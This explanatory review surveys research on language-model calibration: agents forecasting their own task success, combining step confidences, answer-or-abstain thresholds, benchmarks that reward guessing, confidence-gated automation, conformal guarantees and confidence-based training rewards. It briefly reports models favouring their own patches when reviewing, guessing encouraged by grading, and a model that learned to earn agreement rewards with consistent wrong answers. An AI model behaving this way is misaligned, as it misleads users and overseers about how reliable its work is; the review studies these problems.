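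A second agent, running on the same model as the first, made the predictions. Before the first agent started, the second saw the task and could read the code but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the first quarter, half or three quarters of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). In a variant of this review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving a probability.

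Each cell below gives the mean predicted chance of success, then the AUROC for separating successes from failures. Some of the means are the sum of the published overconfidence and the success rate.

| Moment of the prediction | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |
| Before the work | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
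| After a quarter of the steps | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| After half | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| After three quarters | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| After the work | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |

Nearly all the predictions were too high, and none separated successes from failures well. For all three models, the estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review afterwards, although the reviewing agent had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the task's difficulty. The differences in AUROC are not statistically significant. With 100 tasks, the 95 per cent interval for the AUROC of GPT's estimates before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Gemini's best estimates came halfway through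 the work and later.

GPT and Claude became less confident as the work went on. Claude's estimate fell on 97 per cent of the tasks, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so a larger drop did not indicate failure. After three quarters of the steps, Claude predicted a 17 per cent chance of success on average. Once it saw the finished patches, it predicted 61 per cent.

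Telling the model to look for bugs gave the lowest ECE of any single review, before or after the work. It lowered the review's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, but more than doubled the cost. Lowering every estimate would also reduce an overconfident model's ECE, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates fell more for failed patches. GPT's estimates fell about as much for failures (0.12) as for successes (0.11). Recalibrating GPT's ordinary reviews reduced their ECE to 0.01, though forecasting 35 per cent for every patch would do as well.

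For the other two models, the search for bugs seems to have found real problems. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 for failures and 0.08 for successes, and Gemini's by 0.18 and 0.05, although neither model's difference is statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary review put the chance of success at 85 per cent for a one-line patch that added a field to a list. The review that looked for bugs found that a later function would leave the field out again and put the chance at 25 per cent, and the patch did fail.

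Asking several models did not help either. Before work on the tasks began, all three models made the same forecast (above or below 50 per cent) on 87 per cent of them, but only 13 per cent of these shared forecasts were right.

Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether agents favour their own model's patches. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. The researchers interpret GPT's ratings as a preference for its own work. However, GPT's patches succeeded more often over the full set of tasks, so both models' ratings may simply reflect the quality of the patches.

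### Confidence during the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents to estimate their own chance of success after every tool call. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, some of which were the same model with and without reasoning, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming problems. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

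At first, the Sonnet models got better at separating successes from failures, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they failed too, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start. Only four of the ten configurations were significantly better at predicting the outcome after they had finished than after the first step. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than the others.

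Claude models became more confident during the work in Barkan and colleagues' study and less confident in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the set-up probably matters too. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. Changes in confidence during a task may therefore depend as much on which agent gives the estimate, and on the prompt, as on how the work is going.

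Experience of failure helped only some models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine short programming contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Even after eight contracts, with the earlier results still in view, every model predicted a success rate above 50 per cent. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 still earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

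### Why step confidences can't simply be multiplied

One might try to calculate an agent's confidence in a whole task by multiplying its confidence in each step. If it takes 50 steps and is 98 per cent sure of each, the product is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. This is the chance that every step is right only if the steps succeed or fail independently. The general rule is

P(all steps right) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

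where each factor after the first is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. Suppose the only risk is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has misread the task, in which case every step is wrong. Each step then has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and so do all 50 together. Multiplying the separate confidences would give 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent.

Even if calculated accurately, the probability that every step is correct would not equal the agent's chance of success. An agent can succeed despite a bad edit if it sees a test fail and corrects the mistake. It can also fail after 50 correct steps by stopping before the task is finished. Multiplying the step confidences compounds their errors. If confidence is 98 per cent at each of 50 independent steps but the true chance of being right is 95 per cent, the product is 0.36 when it should be 0.08.

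*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) multiplies confidences in claims about the result instead of confidences in steps. A language model reads the record of an agent's work and splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims. Each should be necessary for success, and together they should be sufficient. For a bug fix, the claims might be that the reported bug is gone and that nothing else broke. The model attaches evidence from the record to each claim, rates each claim in a separate call and multiplies the ratings. A mistake the agent later corrected need not lower the overall confidence.

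The claims may still depend on each other. Without knowing how, one can only say that the chance that *n* claims with confidences *c*ᵢ all hold lies within these limits:

max(0, Σᵢ cᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ minᵢ cᵢ

If two claims have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 of being correct, the probability that both are correct is between 0.7 and 0.8, and the product is 0.72. For ten claims at 0.9, the probability that all are correct is between 0 and 0.9, so the product, 0.35, is little more than a guess. King and colleagues use the product as an approximation.

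GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 carried out the tasks used to test the method. A smaller model, Qwen-3.8 27B, rated the results, either directly or through the graph of claims. EnterpriseOps-Gym contains office workflows, and SkillsBench contains long tasks that require special skills.

| Tasks | Success rate | Direct rating, ECE / AUROC | Graph of claims, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
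| SWE-bench Verified, harder tasks | 73% | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.09 / 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 39% | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.13 / 0.62 |
| SkillsBench | 49% | 0.41 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

The graph greatly improved calibration but hardly changed how well confidence separated successes from failures, except on the programming tasks, where the separation got worse. Much of the improvement in calibration seems to come from multiplication lowering scores that are too high. On a separate set of EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, King and colleagues combined the same ratings in several ways. Multiplying them gave an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.67, while taking the lowest rating gave an ECE of 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.72.

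The product can also be low because the graph includes claims that are not necessary for success. Other language models checked samples of the graphs and judged many of the claims unnecessary. Each unnecessary claim lowers the product a little, which may partly cancel the overconfidence in the individual ratings. How much it cancels depends on the model that builds and rates the graph. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Qwen, the average confidence on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 15 per cent, far below the agents' success rate of 39 per cent.

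## Deciding by confidence

A person or a program can use a confidence score to decide whether to give an answer, withhold it or have someone check it. The confidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

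*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − *c*

This is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 0 when there is no penalty for mistakes, 0.5 when *c* is 1, and 0.9 when *c* is 9. In Ghosh and colleagues' test, *c* was 2, so the threshold was 0.67.

The rule depends on the true chance of being right, but a system has only its confidence score. Suppose *c* is 2 and a model reports 0.9 for answers that are right 60 per cent of the time. The model answers, because 0.9 is above 0.67, and earns 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2 points per question. It would do better by never answering. Miscalibration does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged. If the same answers were right 80 per cent of the time, the model would still be overconfident, but it would be right to answer and would earn 0.4 points per question.

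The threshold changes if a person can check the answer. Suppose a check costs *k* points and always leads to a right answer, so that it earns 1 − *k*. Skipping the check is better only if

1 − *p* < *k*/(1 + *c*)

If the system loses 9 points for a mistake and half a point for a check, it should act alone only when the chance of a mistake is below 5 per cent.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

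Most benchmarks set *c* to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models still produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. A typical grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining, as it does with the 0-or-1 reward in RLVR. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed graded this way. In the other, WildBench, a language model rates responses on a scale, but the instructions may still lead it to rate "I don't know" below a fair response that contains a false statement.

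The paper also explains why pretrained models invent facts. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a model can't infer it from patterns in the rest of the data. The share of facts like birthdays that appear exactly once in the data is an estimate of how much is missing. Under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated pretrained model hallucinates on these facts at least about that often. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent wrong. Post-training can teach the model to answer "I don't know", but this lowers its score on the benchmarks that developers use to compare models.

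*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and had an error rate above three-quarters. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in each question, with an instruction to answer only if confidence is above *t*, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the threshold rule solved for *c*, so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) They want to change existing benchmarks in this way because leaderboards rarely include separate tests for hallucination.

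The *Nature* paper tested the idea on four frontier models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, to find which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. In this remedy, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. Each cell below gives the average score without the remedy, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
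|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's plain accuracy but raised every score that penalised mistakes, even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped models make better decisions about when to answer, even without the remedy. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

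A penalty can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but with an unstated penalty of 1 it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and Grok 4. Its two scores imply that it answered 37 per cent of the questions correctly and 30 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the remaining third.

With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right.

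Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions. A model could therefore learn to abstain when the instructions include a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when they don't. The right penalty also depends on the situation, since a wrong figure for a lift's capacity can do more harm than a wrongly expanded acronym. A grader that marks answers only as right, wrong or abstained also gives no credit for saying "I would guess" when that is appropriate.

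The argument also proves only that guessing raises scores, not how many of today's hallucinations result from that incentive, so it leaves open how much changing the benchmarks would help. A model must also be able to follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found an earlier training method failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. Its own method trains the model to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt, whereas RLCR trains it to state a number that a separate rule must turn into a decision. *I-CALM* (2026) changes neither the model nor the benchmarks and puts the payoffs in the prompt.

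### Automating only the confident answers

A company that uses a language model for routine decisions could act on the answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) measured how much review work different confidence scores would save. The study used a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which answered 81 per cent of 10,705 test questions correctly. Of these questions, 164 came from TruthfulQA and the rest from SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer.

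The main score comes from a confidence head, a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters that reads the model's final activations at the end of the answer. It was trained on about 75,000 answers labeled for correctness. For commercial models whose activations aren't available, other classifiers were trained on the text of the passage, question and answer.

The table shows the share of answers the company could act on while keeping their accuracy at a target. The last column shows this share when the same scores are applied to six other sets of questions with passages, none of which were used in training.

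| Score | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 95%, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Classifier on the text (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| The same model judging its answer | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

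With the confidence head and a target of 95 per cent, about 3 per cent of all answers are wrong and go unreviewed. Of the answers sent to reviewers, 43 per cent are wrong, so reviewers spend their time on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Token probability has an AUROC only 0.08 below the confidence head's, but at 95 per cent accuracy it covers only a quarter as many answers. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on how few of the highest-scoring answers are wrong.

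If the company had chosen a score by its calibration, it would have wrongly picked stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the confidence head. Platt scaling then lowered the head's ECE to 0.006, but it can't fix the poor ranking from stated confidence.

The AUROC of 0.88 almost entirely reflects performance on SQuAD. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the head reached only 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.53 to 0.70, and the model's judgement of its own answers reached 0.66. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. It also used only one small model, and a larger one might judge its own answers better.

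### Setting the threshold on held-out answers

To set a threshold, a developer needs labelled answers that were not used to train the confidence score. They sort these answers by confidence, compute the accuracy of the answers above each possible threshold, and choose the lowest threshold that meets the accuracy target. Some thresholds meet the target only by chance, so the developer should measure accuracy above the chosen threshold again on other labelled answers.

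Alves and Vermeersch checked their thresholds by choosing each one on nine-tenths of the test answers and measuring accuracy on the remaining tenth, in rotation. The confidence head still met every target. A linear text classifier with a threshold chosen for 97 per cent accuracy reached only 94.2 per cent, almost doubling the intended error rate. That threshold accepted only about 300 answers, so a few that were correct by chance could easily have inflated the accuracy measured when it was chosen.

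Such a check estimates the error rate less precisely when there are fewer accepted answers. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if 50 of 1,000 are wrong. Ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 accepted answers with no mistakes.

### What conformal methods guarantee

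Conformal methods choose thresholds that give a mathematical guarantee, even with a limited number of labelled examples and a poor confidence score. The simplest version produces a set of possible answers. Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers, and for each one records 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. For a new question, the set includes every option whose value, calculated the same way, is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, the value for its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 values, so the set has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing that option.

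An agent could act when the set contains one option and ask for help when it contains several, but its actions may be right less than 90 per cent of the time, because the guarantee is an average over all questions, including those on which it asks for help. Suppose half of the sets contain one option, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and all the larger sets include the right option. Then 90 per cent of the sets include the right option, as guaranteed, but one in five of the agent's actions is wrong.

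Conformal risk control extends the idea to abstaining. Let *W*(*t*) be the number of wrong answers that the system would give to *n* labelled questions at threshold *t*. The developer chooses the lowest *t* for which

(*W*(*t*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The chance that the system answers a new question wrongly is then at most α. With 999 labelled questions and an α of 0.05, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. α is a limit on the share of all questions, including those the system declines, so if the system answers only a fifth of them, as many as a quarter of its answers could be wrong.

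A developer can limit the error rate among the answers a system gives by running a statistical test at each threshold, in an order fixed beforehand, and stopping when the labelled answers no longer rule out an error rate above the target. The developer might then be able to guarantee that, with 95 per cent probability over the choice of labelled questions, at most 5 per cent of the given answers are wrong. Alves and Vermeersch describe both kinds of risk control but don't claim such a guarantee for their own thresholds.

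The guarantees assume that the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. This is true if both are random draws from the same population, but not once users begin to ask different kinds of questions. For example, the rule for reasoning steps missed its target when it was applied to GSM8K instead of arithmetic problems. Even when the assumption holds, the error rate can be far above the target on one topic and below it on others. A guarantee also does not improve a weak confidence score, so a system with a weak score may have to decline most questions to meet its target.

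### When to recalibrate

On the six new datasets, Alves and Vermeersch's model got 65 per cent of the questions right, compared with 81 per cent on the original ones. With the confidence head's threshold kept at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95 to 88 per cent. A stricter threshold could restore 95 per cent accuracy, but coverage would fall to a third of its original level. The head's AUROC also fell, from 0.88 to 0.83. Raising it would require a better confidence score, for instance from training the head on the new kind of question.

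A developer should recalibrate after changing the model, the prompt or the sampling settings, or when the system takes on a new kind of question. Gradual changes are harder to notice, because reviewers normally see only the answers below the threshold. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that reviewers also check some high-confidence answers. If the target error rate is 5 per cent, a random sample of 200 accepted answers should contain about ten mistakes. Fewer than one in a hundred such samples would contain twenty or more by chance, so the developer should choose a new threshold if that happens.

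### Certainty as a training reward

Developers can also use confidence to decide which responses a model should learn from. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, does this without correctness labels. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer is treated as the correct one, and every response that matches it gets a reward of 1. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the AIME 2024 questions, without the answers, roughly tripled its accuracy on those questions.

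Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), instead rewards certainty about each token. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution and averages this over the *n* tokens of a response. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of token *j* at position *i*,

self-certainty = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*V*) Σⱼ log(*V* × *p*ᵢⱼ)

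With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 0.51 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Zhao and colleagues report that training on mathematics problems with self-certainty as the reward improved performance in mathematics about as much as training with the correct answers did, and that the improvement carried over better to writing code.

Neither reward gives the model new information about which answers are right. They can still raise accuracy, because a model that solves a problem in six attempts out of ten can learn to solve it almost every time. But when the most common answer is wrong, the same training makes the right answer even rarer. In Ding's audit, 48 per cent of GPT-4.1's high-agreement majority answers on GPQA were wrong, so training on them would have reinforced many mistakes.

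Zuo and colleagues point out that most of the rewards can be correct even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose three of ten responses give the same wrong number, one gives the right number, and the other six give six different wrong numbers. Those six correctly get a reward of zero. But only the three matching responses get a positive reward, so training still makes their wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

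Long training on agreement can make this worse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that rewarding agreement raised accuracy at first. But the model later learned to earn the reward by giving consistent wrong answers, and its accuracy collapsed.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses confidence more cautiously, to teach a model when to abstain. The method trains the model to decline when its token probabilities are low and to keep its own answer otherwise. On six models, there was no detectable difference in hallucination rate between this method and one that used correctness labels, when both answered the same share of questions. However, 36 per cent of all answers were wrong but too confident for the method to flag, so the model was trained on those mistakes.

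### What readers infer from an answer

Most users never see a confidence score, so they judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's judgements of language models' answers with the models' own probabilities. Participants read answers and explanations from models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did.

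Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at recognising right answers. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of an explanation to the model's probability, so that a doubtful answer sounded doubtful. This works only as well as the probability does, because a wrong answer with a high probability will still sound certain.

### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

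A fluent suggestion can also affect how people decide whether they know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong.

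In the last three experiments, participants in some groups earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the fourth study, participants saw the advice without asking for it.

| Study | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (repeat of 1a) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
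| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI advice gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

Participants rated their confidence only in the second study. When no money was at stake, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Asking about confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why fewer of them declined to answer in this study than in the others.

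Under the payments in these studies, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 0.5. In the second study, participants with AI and money at stake got 17 per cent of the questions right and 81 per cent wrong. They lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about 1 cent. Both groups would have done better by declining every question. Money did make people more careful, and in the second study it reduced the number of questions on which they consulted the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six.

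Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest of the six questions right, so expecting good advice wasn't unreasonable. When advice is usually right, it makes sense to decline less often. The researchers accept that they don't know whether usually correct advice would reduce declining by as much.

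The experiments measured people's confidence but did not show participants the model's. As IBM Think noted in an interview with Capraro, the experiments also tested no safeguards, so they provide no evidence on whether a label showing the model's uncertainty would have made people more willing to decline.
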